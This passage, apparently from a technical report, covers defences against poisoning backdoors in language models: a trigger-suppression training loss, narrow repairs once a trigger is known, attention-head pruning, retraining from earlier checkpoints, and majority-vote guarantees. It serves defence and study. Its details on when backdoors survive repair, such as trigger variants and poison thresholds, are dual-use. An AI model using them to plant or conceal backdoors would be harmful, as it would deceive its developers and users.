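CE is the ordinary training loss for giving the correct answer y to instruction x. The instruction x_d contains one of the defenders' triggers, y_d is the string of random words paired with that trigger, and π is the probability the model gives to an answer. The function σ turns the ratio into a value between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight, set here to 0.1. Minimising L makes the correct answer more likely than the random words, even when the trigger is present.

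This nearly eliminated all four attacks on Qwen3-8B and an older Llama model, but it also made Qwen3-8B worse at following ordinary instructions. After clean training, the model followed 90.4% of them well, compared with 78.0% to 84.9% after poisoning and 76.6% to 81.2% after the repair. The method's first stage takes place during fine-tuning, so a developer with a finished model would have to repeat the fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works on backdoors from pretraining.

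If the auditor has recovered the trigger, the developer can make a narrower repair. Li and colleagues report recovering the trigger of their length backdoor without the training data and then training the model to ignore it. The developer should test such a repair with variations of the trigger, because the model may stop responding to the exact phrase but still respond to similar ones.

Deleting parts of the model is less promising. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to each other. The success rate of attacks on refusal fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Attacks on tone were harder to remove. Deleting 90% of each model made them more successful, even though knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

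### When to train again

A developer who trains a new model on a cleaned corpus doesn't have to determine whether a repair to the old model only hid the backdoor. This works only if the developer has found enough of the poison to keep the new model from learning the same backdoor.

How much training the developer must repeat depends on where the poison entered. If it came from a post-training dataset, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before that stage. For Olmo 3's larger model, this would mean repeating at most nine of the 56 days of training. If the poison was in the midtraining data, the developer must repeat midtraining and everything after it.

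Poison from pretraining is expensive to remove, but restarting from an early checkpoint might save some time. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly through a training run, a checkpoint from a fifth of the way through would have been trained on about 50. That is below the threshold for a simple backdoor, so the developer could continue from there on the cleaned corpus. This estimate is extrapolated from the experiment by Souly and colleagues and is untested, so a cautious developer would start from the beginning. The cost of full retraining is easier to justify than an untested repair if the model can run commands or give medical advice.

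### Guarantees by majority vote

Some training methods come with a mathematical guarantee against poison, even if nobody can identify the poisoned documents. In one such method, the developer splits the training data into parts that share no documents, trains a separate model on each part, and chooses each answer by a vote across the models. A poisoned document can influence only the model trained on it.

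Suppose the winning answer gets v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. In the worst case, m poisoned documents corrupt m different models, and each of these takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. The result therefore can't change as long as

m < (v₁ − v₂) / 2.

For example, if 90 of 100 models choose one answer and 10 choose another, up to 39 poisoned documents can't change the outcome, whatever those documents contain. This doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is true.

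To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if the models would otherwise all agree. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining mix that many ways would leave about 12 billion tokens for each. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 600 million parameters, which would be far weaker than one trained on the whole corpus. All 501 models would also have to run for every answer. To tolerate 40,000 poisoned documents, the developer would need more than 80,000 models.

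Voting is also awkward for free text, because two models can give the same answer in different words. The models could vote on each token in turn, but one changed token can alter everything that follows.

Assigning all of one owner's pages to the same part would make the guarantee depend on the number of owners rather than the number of documents. Eleven models in full agreement could then tolerate five malicious owners, however much each one published. But an attacker who registers six domains under different names would exceed that limit. Voting is more practical for the small classifiers that filter a corpus, since they take little compute to train and choose from a fixed set of labels.
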